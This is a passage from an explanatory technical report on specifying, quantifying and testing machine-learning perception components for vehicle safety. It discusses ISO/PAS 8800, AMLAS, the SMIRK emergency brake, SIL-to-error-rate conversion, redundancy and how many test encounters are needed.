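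All three methods fit between the hazard analysis and the training of the network, and a company could combine them. It could use AI-FSM for management, ISO/PAS 8800 to derive the requirements for a road vehicle, and AMLAS for the argument that connects the evidence.

ISO is turning ISO/PAS 8800 into a series of full International Standards, and it registered two projects for the series on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the vocabulary and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements and an AI safety lifecycle for any AI technology, leaving refinements for particular methods, such as machine learning, to later parts. Registration is an early stage, so for now a company developing a neural network detector has only the 2024 specification to work from. The refinements for machine learning, which matter most to that company, may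 be among the last to appear.

### Nine requirements from one

Abbaspour and colleagues worked through the ISO/PAS 8800 inputs for the hands-off driving feature that can wrongly offer to take over on a road beside a motorway. They started from one requirement, that the system use diverse sensing to make sure the car is inside its ODD, and ended with nine requirements for the perception software.

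Three of the nine requirements limit how often the learned model may be wrong. Any fall in its accuracy must be less than 1% when GPS is off by 5 metres, the camera image is noisy or the weather is moderately bad. It must be right at least 99% of the time in normal conditions by day and night, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Its accuracy may differ by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between dry and wet roads. The other six concern the system around the model, including how it combines GPS, camera and radar, how often it checks their calibration (every 10 minutes), and how old its map may be (up to 24 hours).

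The limits of 99% accuracy and one false classification in ten hours are hard to reconcile. The software has to compute its confidence at least five times a second, which gives at least 180,000 results in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 of every 180,000 to be wrong. If "one false classification" means a single episode, however long it lasts, both limits can hold, but the episode could last six minutes, which is a long time to drive hands-off on the wrong road. A requirement limiting how long an error may last would be more useful than either number.

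Another of the nine could itself cause an accident. If the car's estimated position drifts more than 3 metres from the map within 30 seconds, the system must alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less until it has restored its calibration. On a motorway, a car at 10 km/h is a serious danger to the traffic behind it. The reaction to a detected fault is a new vehicle behaviour, so the hazard analysis has to cover it too.

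The example is presented as a proof of concept, and its numbers are not derived from a risk target. It shows clearly how each input leads to a different kind of requirement, but it stops before the dataset requirements and so omits the link that ISO/PAS 8800 emphasises.

### Pedestrian braking in a simulator

SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake that Borg and colleagues developed, is an early case that goes all the way from a system requirement to the data. The team followed AMLAS and published all 34 of the documents and other items it prescribes. They limited the ODD to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line.

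The system requirement is that SMIRK brakes "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split it in the middle. For the "if", the component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports an object less than 4 seconds from collision. For the "only if", it must reject input that does not resemble the training data. At 70 km/h, a car travels 78 metres in 4 seconds, which explains why most of the detailed limits apply up to 80 metres:

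| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% within 80 metres |
| Missed pedestrians | At most 7% within 50 metres |
| False detections | At most 0.1% per image within 80 metres |
| Misses in a row | In 99% of sequences of five images, at most one image misses the pedestrian |
| Position | Within 50 centimetres of the true position |
| Speed | At least ten images per second |

The limit on sequences is stricter than it looks. If a detector missed a pedestrian in 7% of images, independently from one image to the next, about 4% of its five-image sequences would contain two or more misses, but the limit allows only 1%. In practice, the share would probably be higher, because consecutive images are nearly identical and misses tend to come in runs.

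The limit on false detections, by contrast, depends on the rest of the design. At ten images a second, a rate of 0.1% would mean one false pedestrian detection every 100 seconds if the network ran all the time. SMIRK runs the network only when the radar has detected an object on a collision course, so most of these errors never occur. In a car without a radar, the same limit would allow so many false detections that the automatic braking would be unusable.

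Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and confirmed by experiment that it suited SMIRK. The target therefore reflects what the network could achieve rather than what is needed to limit the risk to pedestrians. The 4 seconds have a firmer basis because the team checked the figure, which came from an earlier design, against braking distances at different speeds.

The team meets the requirement to reject unfamiliar input with what it calls a safety cage. A second network, the anomaly detector, compares each image with the training data, and a few hand-written rules check plausibility, for example that pedestrians do not fly. The cage handles a traffic cone that the pedestrian detector mistakes for a person. It would do little about a life-size poster of a pedestrian, because the poster resembles the training data, so the translated requirement covers less than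 the original "only if". If a real pedestrian looks unfamiliar, the cage also rejects that image and the car does not brake. Borg and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the formula they used to select the best trained model, and they advise the whole project team to agree on it.

### From requirements to images

SMIRK's data requirements cover relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy, the same four headings that *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes for AMLAS in general. Relevant data come from the same camera model as the product, for example, and complete data cover night as well as day if the camera works around the clock. Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements and linked them to the requirements on the component in a matrix. For instance, the limit on missed pedestrians leads to the requirement that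 the data include every type of pedestrian in the ODD.

One of SMIRK's accuracy requirements is that the boxes in the data be no more than 10% too large. The AMLAS guidance uses the same wording for a requirement on the model, which has a different meaning because developers can check labels before training but can check the network's own boxes only afterwards. Accurate labels make accurate output more likely but don't guarantee it, so a team would normally want both requirements.

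The matrix lists the limit on consecutive misses as unrelated to the data. That seems wrong for the test data at least, because consecutive misses can be counted only in sequences of images. SMIRK's images come in sequences at ten images per second, so the omission had no consequences there.

Written data requirements also let an outsider find gaps in the data by comparing the requirements with the list of scenarios, without looking at any images. The simulator produced 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, 4,928 in all. The requirements say the data must include pedestrians from standing still up to running at 15 km/h, but the simulated pedestrians move at 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres per second, so none of them stands still. Borg and colleagues mention elsewhere that stationary pedestrians must trigger the brake and are difficult for some detection systems.

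A second discrepancy is harder to judge. The training images show only three of the eight figures, two men and a woman, so the network never trains on a child. Keeping some figures out of training is sensible, because the tests then show whether the network recognises people it hasn't seen. But the requirement that "the data samples" cover all types of pedestrian doesn't specify whether it applies to the training set, the test set or both together. For a detector on real roads, it would be safer to read it as applying to each set separately.

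### Estimating the charge of a battery

Some learned components have a clearly defined output, such as a battery's state of charge, which is the remaining charge as a percentage of capacity. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together to a neural network that estimates state of charge from voltage, current and temperature. An estimate that is too low can lead to overcharging. The battery may then overheat and, in the worst case, release gas into the passenger compartment.

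The researchers treated the network as a sensor, which gave them a ready list of failure modes from ISO 26262: the signal can go out of range, have a constant offset, get stuck at a plausible value, or oscillate. They placed a conventional monitor next to the network. It uses voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to overheating. They then went through the standard's safety measures for sensors and assigned each to the monitor or to the network. Three concerns remained for the AI side:

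- Detect stuck or oscillating signals during operation.
- Detect stuck signals and offsets by comparing the network's output with the expected output for fixed test patterns.
- Detect input that is out of range and respond to it properly.

They also ask assessors to check that the training data are good enough and stay valid as the vehicle ages and conditions change.

To illustrate the tests, they held a single bit of one input signal at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle and compared the network's estimates with those from intact data. They ran 372 experiments, testing 62 bits in each of the three signals, once at 0 and once at 1. Faults in the voltage signal caused the largest errors and faults in the temperature signal the smallest, although bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other two. The size of an input disturbance therefore doesn't reliably predict the output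 error, so a robustness requirement has to limit the output error directly. The effect also depended on the battery's condition. One stuck voltage bit mattered only below about 44% charge, so a test with a full battery would have missed it.

Skoglund and colleagues do not set a limit on acceptable error, so their three concerns are closer to topics for requirements than to requirements. A testable requirement might be that the estimate falls no more than 5 percentage points below the true charge if any one input signal freezes. The evidence is also limited, because the network learned from only six discharge cycles and overcharging happens during charging. The researchers consider the results illustrative for charging too and point out that a low estimate at the end of a discharge carries over into the next charge.

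The division of labour between the monitor and the network is the most useful part of the case, but it transfers least well to pedestrian detection. The researchers note that the complex component keeps some safety requirements of its own unless the monitor can intervene in every one of its failure modes. A simple monitor can use voltage and temperature to recognise an overheating battery, but no comparably simple rule recognises a pedestrian the detector has missed. Even for the battery, the monitor and the network both depend on the voltage, so one stuck signal could make both wrong if they read the same sensor.

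### "Pedestrian" has no complete specification

SMIRK must brake for "a pedestrian on collision course", but its robustness requirements cover only upright pedestrians. The team says it did not design the system for people who sit or lie on the road. The detector's requirements therefore leave out a person who has fallen in front of the car, even though the system requirement covers them.

Simon Burton and colleagues describe a gap between intended and specified behaviour. The people who commission an automatic brake intend it to keep the car from hitting anyone. They can't list every way a person might appear on the road, which could include wearing a costume, carrying a mattress or, for a child, sitting inside a cardboard box. A network can therefore meet every written requirement and still behave in ways they didn't intend.

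Engineers must decide which objects justify an emergency stop even if the requirement doesn't mention pedestrians. A requirement to brake for any solid object more than 30 centimetres high needs no definition of a pedestrian, and it would cover the man on the ground if his shoulder reached that height. But the car would also brake for traffic cones and empty boxes, which Borg and colleagues count as ghost braking, and a lorry close behind could hit it.

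It also helps to write down what the specification leaves out. According to Imrie and colleagues, Burton and colleagues proposed contracts for machine learning in automated driving, which specify a component's safety guarantees and the assumptions they depend on. A contract for the emergency brake's detector could guarantee that it finds upright pedestrians at least 30 pixels high, assuming that nobody is lying in the road. That assumption is sometimes false, but because it is written down, somebody has to deal with it. The team might use a radar to detect people lying down, lower the top speed, or openly accept the remaining risk. Without the contract, the person who writes the braking software may believe that the detector finds everybody.

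### Training data as a detailed requirement

A team that cannot define a pedestrian in words can still show examples. If the data include a labelled picture of a worker half out of a manhole, the label determines whether he counts as a pedestrian. On this view, the training data are a very detailed requirement that the written text only summarises. This fits how the technology works, since training data already replace much of a conventional specification.

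Labels can express a safety judgement. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer classifier, for which at least three experts must check each image and label it as cancerous if in doubt. This shifts the network's errors towards false alarms, which are usually less harmful than missed cancers. For the emergency brake, neither kind of error is safe. If labellers mark every doubtful shape as a pedestrian, the car will miss fewer people but brake more often for shadows.

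A set of examples does not cover every case that a written requirement would. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three errors that separate a trained network from the ideal function. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent that function, the data are only a sample of all possible inputs, and training may stop at a solution that is not the best one for the data. If the data are the requirement, the sampling error is a gap in the specification, while the other two mean that the network fails to meet the specification. A failed test does not show which error caused it, so a developer whose pedestrian detector misses a woman with a pram may not know whether to collect more examples with prams or change the network.

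The main objection is that nobody can review data for completeness the way they can review a text. Someone reading a 40-page specification may notice that it never mentions wheelchairs. A reviewer who looked at a million images for one second each would need 35 eight-hour working days and still wouldn't know what the images lack.

Reviews of text can even provide an estimate of how many problems the reviewers missed. Borg and colleagues had people from several organisations inspect their requirements separately, then compared the findings using capture-recapture. If one reviewer finds 20 problems and another finds 15, with 10 in common, the second has found half of the first one's problems and so probably about half of all problems. That suggests 30 in total. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate covers only problems that these reviewers could have noticed. Even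 so, there is no equally simple calculation for images that nobody collected.

A good approach is to review the data requirements and have a program count the images. SMIRK's team did roughly this. When they inspected the system requirements, they added two missing ones, that the detector find pedestrians of any size and of any appearance. If each image is labelled with the weather, the light and the type of person, a program can report which combinations are absent. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Covering five kinds of weather and three levels of light would increase SMIRK's 4,928 scenarios to 73,920, even with only one pedestrian on an empty road. The program also can't find gaps in attributes that nobody thought to record, such as whether the pedestrian is carrying an umbrella.

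Written specifications are also far from complete, as the British study of control-system incidents suggests, and they can be ambiguous. Imrie and colleagues require that a small delivery vehicle "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". They presumably mean that the probability of a collision must not exceed 0.1, but a literal reader could take the sentence to permit nine collisions in ten missions. These flaws make the objection less one-sided but don't remove it, because a colleague who reads that sentence can see the whole requirement and correct it in a minute.

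A monitor for unfamiliar images can protect against gaps in the data, because it only has to detect cases the data did not cover. As with SMIRK's safety cage, detection helps only if the car has a sensible fallback, and an emergency braking system with a person 20 metres ahead may not have one.

The detector therefore needs both written requirements and images. The images settle borderline cases that no text could list, and reviewers can check the images against the text. The test images matter most. If developers set aside part of the training collection for testing, both parts share the same omissions and labelling policy, and the detector may pass by repeating the mistakes in its labels. AMLAS requires verification data that have not influenced the training. It would be even better for separate people to choose the test images from the written requirements, without first looking at the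 training set.

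## Can a safety integrity level be turned into an error rate for a learned component?

People often compare a model's accuracy with the failure rates that SILs allow, although the two have different units. Accuracy is measured per input, usually per image, while a SIL limits dangerous failures per hour or per demand. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy and conclude that this falls short of what SIL standards require. The gap looks enormous because 99% accuracy means one error in 100 inputs, while even SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

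Lohn (2020) converted a safety integrity level into an error rate in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*. At ten images per second, a system processes 36,000 images an hour. To make at most one error in 1,000 hours, the most lenient rate in his table for aviation, it must get 99.999997% of them right. This calculation is correct if every error is a dangerous failure. For the emergency brake, an error is rarely dangerous, because most images show nobody in the car's path and one missed image delays braking by only a tenth of a second. Lohn offers these figures as a rough guide to the size of the problem and notes that a system can be more reliable than its parts.

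### From hours to encounters

Suppose a driverless version of the invented car meets a pedestrian it must brake for once in 100 hours, and that engineers allow 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. In a million hours the car has 10,000 such encounters and may fail in 0.1 of them. The permitted probability of failure per encounter is

p = L / D = 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

where L is the hourly limit and D the number of encounters per hour. The detector may therefore fail in one encounter in 100,000, provided it gets the whole allowance. If half goes to the camera, the computer and the brakes, the detector's limit is one in 200,000.

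*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) proposes the same calculation, taken from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people near machinery. It requires P > 1 − L/D, where P is the probability that the output stays within a safe range. In the paper's example, the output is a distance with normally distributed errors, so a limit of 10⁻⁵ would mean that the safe range must extend about 4.4 standard deviations either side of the true value. A few thousand measurements can confirm the middle of that distribution but not its far tails, which the limit concerns. Overlooking a pedestrian altogether is also a different kind of failure from misjudging a distance, so the distribution of distance errors is little help in estimating how often it happens.

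The specification also gives fixed values for each SIL. For SIL 3, P must exceed 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. This matches an hourly limit of 10⁻⁷ only if there are about four demands an hour. For a car with one encounter in 100 hours, the fixed value is 400 times stricter than the value from the formula.

IEC 61508 is just as easy to misread, because its per-demand scale applies only to safety functions that act at most once a year. A brake that acts more often must work more reliably each time to achieve the same hourly failure rate. The per-demand scale puts probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ in SIL 4, so the detector's target of 10⁻⁵ seems to belong to the strictest level, although 10⁻⁷ per hour is only the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

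Having a driver relaxes the target by more than a better network is likely to reduce the error rate. If the driver handles 999 encounters in 1,000, the brake has to act only once in 100,000 hours, so p rises to 10⁻² and a detector that works in 99% of those encounters is good enough. This assumes that the driver's lapses and the detector's failures are unrelated, which is doubtful at dusk, when poor light can contribute to both.

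The calculation does not suit needless braking, which can happen at any moment on a clear road, so there are no encounters to divide by. Lohn's method is more accurate here. If a single false detection makes the car brake, then at ten images per second a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows about 3 × 10⁻¹² false detections per image. Designers usually require several detections in a row before the car brakes, which also delays its reaction to real pedestrians.

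### From encounters to images

Developers mostly measure a detector's performance on individual images. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 1% of images, and the camera takes five images between the pedestrian coming into view and the last moment when braking can prevent a collision. If we assume for simplicity that one detection is enough, the car fails only if the detector misses the pedestrian in all five images.

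If the misses are independent, the probability is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is 100,000 times better than the target. If a detector that misses the first image always misses the other four, the probability is 10⁻², which is 1,000 times worse than the target. The detector's accuracy is 99% in both cases. The table gives some values in between, assuming that whether the detector misses an image depends only on whether it missed the previous one.

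| Chance that a miss continues in the next image | Chance of missing all five |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 18% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 50% | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 10⁻² |

The detector meets the target only if fewer than about 18% of misses continue into the next image, which is hard to achieve when the images are taken a fraction of a second apart.

The cause of the misses determines which row applies. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) discuss a car that is waiting to turn left and misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle. If rain causes the errors, they consider it reasonable to treat them as independent from image to image, because the drops keep changing. If the oncoming vehicle's reflective surface causes the errors, they persist, because the surface is the same in every image.

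A detector's average error rate barely changes if it always misses a small group of pedestrians. Suppose that errors are independent for most pedestrians, but the detector always misses one pedestrian in 1,000, perhaps because of an unusual costume. The share of missed images rises from 1% to about 1.1%, which few developers would notice, but the chance of failing in an encounter rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³. The detector can meet the target only if fewer than one pedestrian in 100,000 is invisible to it, and developers cannot tell whether this is true from its accuracy per image.

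Simulations support this emphasis on runs of misses. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates a car following another vehicle and varies how often and for how long the car fails to detect that vehicle. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only up to a rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

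*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Its software keeps tracking a detected object until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive images, and five more consecutive misses lead to a crash. If errors were independent, a detector that missed the object in half of all images would miss it in all 14 images of a given run with a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁵, and one with a 1% miss rate would do so with a probability of 10⁻²⁸. The second figure is not believable, and it mainly shows that the independence assumption is no longer useful.

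Salay and colleagues therefore propose a chain of claims that connects crashes to misses in single images. For each dangerous scenario, they multiply three probabilities: that the scenario occurs, that a hazardous sequence of misses occurs in it, and that the sequence ends in a crash. They then split each scenario by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or darkness, and use a separate formula for each condition to get from misses in single images to sequences of misses. They count only misses that matter for safety, such as those within 20 metres of the car.

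An invented calculation shows what the division by conditions adds:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Chance of failure in an encounter | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Darkness | 9% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Dusk with rain | 1% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total is 7.7 × 10⁻⁶, just inside the target, and dusk with rain contributes about two thirds of it. Improving the detector in daylight would raise its average accuracy but hardly reduce the risk.

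Some errors never matter because of where they occur. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) uses recorded motorway traffic to estimate that only 19.9% of severe perception errors can lead to vehicle failures. The detector could then make severe errors at about five times the failure rate allowed for the vehicle. The estimate assumes that misses do not depend on speed. It would also be too optimistic if misses were more likely in the situations where they are dangerous.

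### A rate or a standard of work?

The calculations so far assume that the detector's errors occur at some rate, as a camera chip's failures do. There is disagreement about whether this assumption is acceptable in functional safety.

Braband and Schäbe would accept this conversion. They compare training with fitting a line to points. The line depends on the sample, and even a careful fit will be wrong about some new points. A network's behaviour is likewise predictable only statistically, so they would assign part of the budget for random dangerous failures to the model.

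Their worked example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. At SIL 1 it may fail in one demand in 10. They give half of this, 0.05, to the hardware and half to the algorithm, and then divide the algorithm's share:

0.05 = α + 2γ, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

Here α is the probability of a dangerous misclassification, calculated with pessimistic values for what the system has learned. The term 2γ covers the chance that the true values are even worse. It adds a penalty for learning from a limited sample, which an ordinary accuracy figure does not include.

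But the example assumes that the measurements follow a known bell curve. Braband and Schäbe call it academic for that reason and pose a harder research challenge, which is to give a safety argument for a classifier of points on a plane when the process that generated the points is unknown. They write that if this proves impossible, at least some classes of AI algorithm cannot be used for safety. A camera image has far more dimensions than a plane, so solving the challenge would be only a first step towards a safety argument for the pedestrian detector.

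On the conventional view, a network's errors are systematic software faults, which should be handled through rigorous development rather than given a rate. This fits a network with frozen weights in one respect, since the same image normally gives the same result. But the scene in front of the camera varies, so the error rate depends on both the detector and its surroundings, and it can change when the car moves to another city.

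A team that relies on an error rate can also leave a fault that it ought to fix. Suppose tests show that the detector fails with one wheelchair user in five, and that wheelchair users make up one encounter in 100,000. This adds 2 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of failure, a fifth of the budget. A team that looked only at the total could leave the detector as it is, but if it treated the failure as systematic, it would have to correct the fault or at least justify not doing so.

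The argument for a rate is that a learned component can give wrong outputs even if its developers followed a reliable process throughout, as Morikawa and Matsubara point out. They also believe that current standards do not allow a design with an explicit probability of failing its safety requirements. On a strict reading, a team would then have to keep correcting a pedestrian detector that nobody can make perfect, or act as if it were perfect. The detector's response to each image is fixed, but pedestrians arrive unpredictably, so its failures in traffic can still have a meaningful frequency.

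Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of error as one. Coding mistakes in the program that runs the network call for review and testing, and an error rate is of little use for them. If the network still misses a few pedestrians after careful training, the team has to measure how often. A team can use both methods, as long as it doesn't treat either as a substitute for the other. The harder objection to an error rate is that it may be impossible to measure at the level required.

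### Starting from the vehicle

The most detailed attempt to combine ISO 26262 with statistics comes from BMW and its partners. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. The method follows ISO 26262 for hardware and software faults and uses statistics for perception errors that remain after careful development.

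They begin with a limit for the whole vehicle. In their example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours of comparable traffic, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the automated system must do better by a chosen margin. They divide this allowance among dangerous scenarios. For short events, they calculate the rate of injuries as

λ_injury = λ_scenario × p_behaviour × p_collision × p_injury

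In one scenario, a car has stopped partly in the lane. This occurs once in 50 hours, always ends in a collision if the system does not react, and is fatal in one collision in 10. If 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour are allowed, the system may fail to react in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of cases. Under the ISO 26262 table, the same event is rated only ASIL B. Werling and colleagues stress that this failure probability cannot be mapped directly to an ASIL, so for a road vehicle, such a target has to be derived from the risk rather than from the ASIL.

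They then identify what makes each sensor perform worse, run designed experiments on a test track, and model how the errors depend on each other. Finally, they simulate many versions of the scenario and add up the injuries. In the example, the first simulation gave 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, more than seven times the allowance for all scenarios together. The car's speed mattered most. The team met its allowance without a better detector by limiting how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in neighbouring lanes. It rejected a shorter wait for repeated detections because that would have made needless braking more frequent.

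Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for starting too late, because it assumes that somebody has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break the vehicle's acceptance criterion down into error rates and other targets for the AI component. They argue that this has not happened for Level 3. ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown but is vague about how to do it. They also note that ISO/PAS 8800 does not distinguish methods by integrity level, so a developer with an ASIL D requirement gets the same list of methods as one with an ASIL A requirement.

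The criticism is fair, but the gap is more between the standards than in ISO/PAS 8800, whose stated scope begins after the allocation. Published examples support the criticism, since neither SMIRK's accuracy limit nor Abbaspour and colleagues' nine requirements came from a risk target.

The BMW framework shows how a company could fill the gap, but outsiders cannot check whether BMW succeeded. Werling and colleagues warn that they sacrificed some realism in their numbers for clarity. They report that customers' cars perform as expected, but they give no data. Motorway traffic jams are also a much narrower setting than a town street with pedestrians.

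### When a second channel lowers the target

No one could show a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for a single sensor, so Werling and colleagues combine camera, lidar and radar. Each has its own neural network, trained on separate data, and the car brakes only if at least two of the networks signal that it should. The car can therefore still brake when one sensor fails to detect an obstacle, and a false detection by one sensor isn't enough to make it brake.

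If each channel fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that two or more fail is about 3p². For the pedestrian brake, the target of 10⁻⁵ then allows each channel to fail in about one encounter in 550 instead of one in 100,000.

Shared causes of failure quickly reduce this advantage. Suppose that one in 100 of the camera's failures has a cause that also blinds the other two channels. If the camera fails in one of every 550 encounters, this alone makes all three channels fail together in about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, which already exceeds the whole target. As a realistic example of a shared cause, Werling and colleagues note that both radar and lidar can have trouble telling a stationary object from its background. A shared cause can also affect both sensing and braking. Rain, for instance, can shorten the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthen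 the car's stopping distance. Different sensors and separate training data reduce such links but are not expected to eliminate them. For example, a shared labelling rule can give all three networks the same blind spot.

Redundancy may relax the numerical target without reducing the development work. Under ISO 26262, decomposition lets a team meet an ASIL D requirement with two ASIL B elements if the elements are sufficiently independent and each meets the original requirement by itself. Werling and colleagues conclude that perception channels fail the second condition because each will sometimes miss an object, so they developed every channel to the original ASIL. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest using three or more differently designed networks, and likewise think each may need the measures for the original ASIL.

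In principle, a conventional monitor can help more. Morikawa and Matsubara would treat the learned component as not safety-related if an independent monitor can detect dangerous outputs and bring the system to a safe state. The monitor then takes over the original SIL or ASIL. For the emergency brake, this could help prevent needless braking but would hardly help with missed pedestrians. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) states that a monitor simpler than the main channel can detect only some of that channel's errors.

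Even a monitor that catches only some of a detector's failures allows the detector a less strict target. If a radar finds 99% of the pedestrians the camera detector misses, the detector's allowed failure rate rises from one in 100,000 encounters to one in 1,000. The 99% must be measured on the pedestrians the camera misses, not on all pedestrians. If the radar finds 99% of all pedestrians but only half of those the camera misses, perhaps because small children are difficult for both to detect, the allowed rate rises only to one in 50,000.

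### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose the team wants to show by testing that the system fails in no more than 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Salay and colleagues take the measured error rate m from N test images and add a margin for chance. For 99% confidence, the margin is

2.58 × √(m(1 − m)/N)

The paper considers the underlying approximation adequate above 30 images, but it isn't adequate for a very good detector. With no observed misses, m and the margin are both zero, so a detector that passed 31 images would appear to be perfect.

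For rare failures, a direct calculation works better. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the probability is no higher than p, the team needs this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

n ≈ 3 / p

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10⁻⁵, that is 300,000 encounters without a failure. If there is one failure, the team needs about 474,000 encounters in all.

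If a car has one encounter every 100 hours, 300,000 encounters take 30 million hours of driving, which would take a thousand cars running day and night almost three and a half years. On a test track with one encounter every five minutes, a single car would need nearly three years without a break. The encounters also must be independent and representative of real traffic. Walking the same 100 actors in front of the car 3,000 times each tests the detector on only 100 people, and adding more trials does not cover conditions that the testers didn't think to include.

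Braband and Schäbe apply the same rule to software that has already been in use. They ask for 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. These figures differ by a factor of 100 because the first matches the strict end of the SIL 1 band and the second matches the lenient end of the SIL 4 band. If both were taken from the same end, they would differ by a factor of 1,000.

Two papers from 1993 made the general case against proving very high reliability by testing. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the necessary tests would take impractically long. Building several versions of a program does not solve the problem, because one cannot assume that the versions fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based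 Systems* by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. If an observer starts with no strong belief about a system, and it then runs for *t* hours without failure, it has only about an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failure.

The Bayesian estimate in the BMW framework seems to need less evidence. After n trials with f failures, Werling and colleagues estimate the probability of failure as

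(f + 1) / (n + 2)

With no failures, about 100,000 trials are enough for a Bayesian estimate of 10⁻⁵, a third of what the 3/p rule requires. This estimate is an average over the possible values of the true probability, which makes it suitable for adding up expected injuries. But after those 100,000 trials, there is still a 37% chance on the same assumptions that the true probability exceeds 10⁻⁵. A regulator who wants confidence that it doesn't should ask for 300,000 trials.

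Bayesian methods can also use evidence other than tests. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, from the design and the review, that a simple braking program has no dangerous fault, and thinks that if it does have one, it fails in one case in 10,000. After 30,000 trials without failure, the expected probability of failure is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Most of that reassurance comes from the assessor's initial belief. Such a belief may be reasonable for a short program that a reviewer can read in full, but nobody has grounds to be 90% sure that a neural network never misses a pedestrian.

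Redundancy also reduces the amount of testing needed, but again only under an assumption, here that the sensors fail independently. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, the estimated failure probability of the voting system is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which would otherwise take about 100,000 trials to establish. But from 1,000 encounters without a joint failure, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that joint failures occur in less than 0.3% of cases. The estimate is almost 300 times lower than that bound, and the difference rests on the engineers' reasons for believing in independence, much as Butler and Finelli warned.

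The same counts appear again for the car that has stopped partly in the lane, but Werling and colleagues misprint the sensors' failure probabilities there as about 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000 instead of 1,000. With the printed values, the voting system would fail in about 10⁻⁷ of cases and meet the target of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but with the correct values it misses the target by a factor of about 20, even if the sensors fail independently.

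Testing is far more practical where a person shares the work. Werling and colleagues mention that one failure in 1,000 hours may be acceptable for a lane-keeping aid, because the driver can correct a gentle drift. About 3,000 failure-free hours would demonstrate that rate. If a driver handles 999 pedestrians in 1,000, demonstrating the emergency brake's target of 10⁻² would take only 300 encounters, which a test track could provide in a few days. Those encounters would have to resemble the ones in which drivers fail, with poor light, a distracted driver and a pedestrian who appears late.

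## How are hazards analysed when the failure modes are not all known?

Engineers can make test-track encounters resemble dangerous ones only if they know what makes an encounter dangerous for the pedestrian detector. They can list the ways its output can be wrong without looking inside it. It can miss a pedestrian, mark one who isn't there, mark one too late, put the box in the wrong place, or make some mixture of these errors. But they can't list all the circumstances that cause the errors. Engineers know from decades of maintenance records that a valve sticks because of dirt, corrosion or a broken spring, whereas a network might miss a man because of the light, his coat, the wall behind him or a combination that nobody has thought of.

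According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, analysts also lack individual statements of required behaviour, because training data replace much of the written specification. An analyst of ordinary braking software can take each requirement and ask what happens if the program violates it. This works for the detector's few written requirements, but not for the many distinctions its network has learned from images.

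Fixes can also interfere with one another. In conventional software, engineers usually design each safeguard so that they can verify it separately. But if a team adds 5,000 images of people with umbrellas to a detector's training set, training adjusts the same weights the detector uses to recognise everyone else, and the new detector may be worse at finding people with prams.

Tests of a neural network also reveal fewer gaps than tests of ordinary software. Testers of ordinary software work from both the specification and the structure of the program, which partly match. If wheelchairs are in the specification but no part of the program deals with them, a tester can notice the gap. A neural network has no identifiable part for wheelchairs, so a tester can't notice the gap from its structure.

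### Listing deviations with guide words

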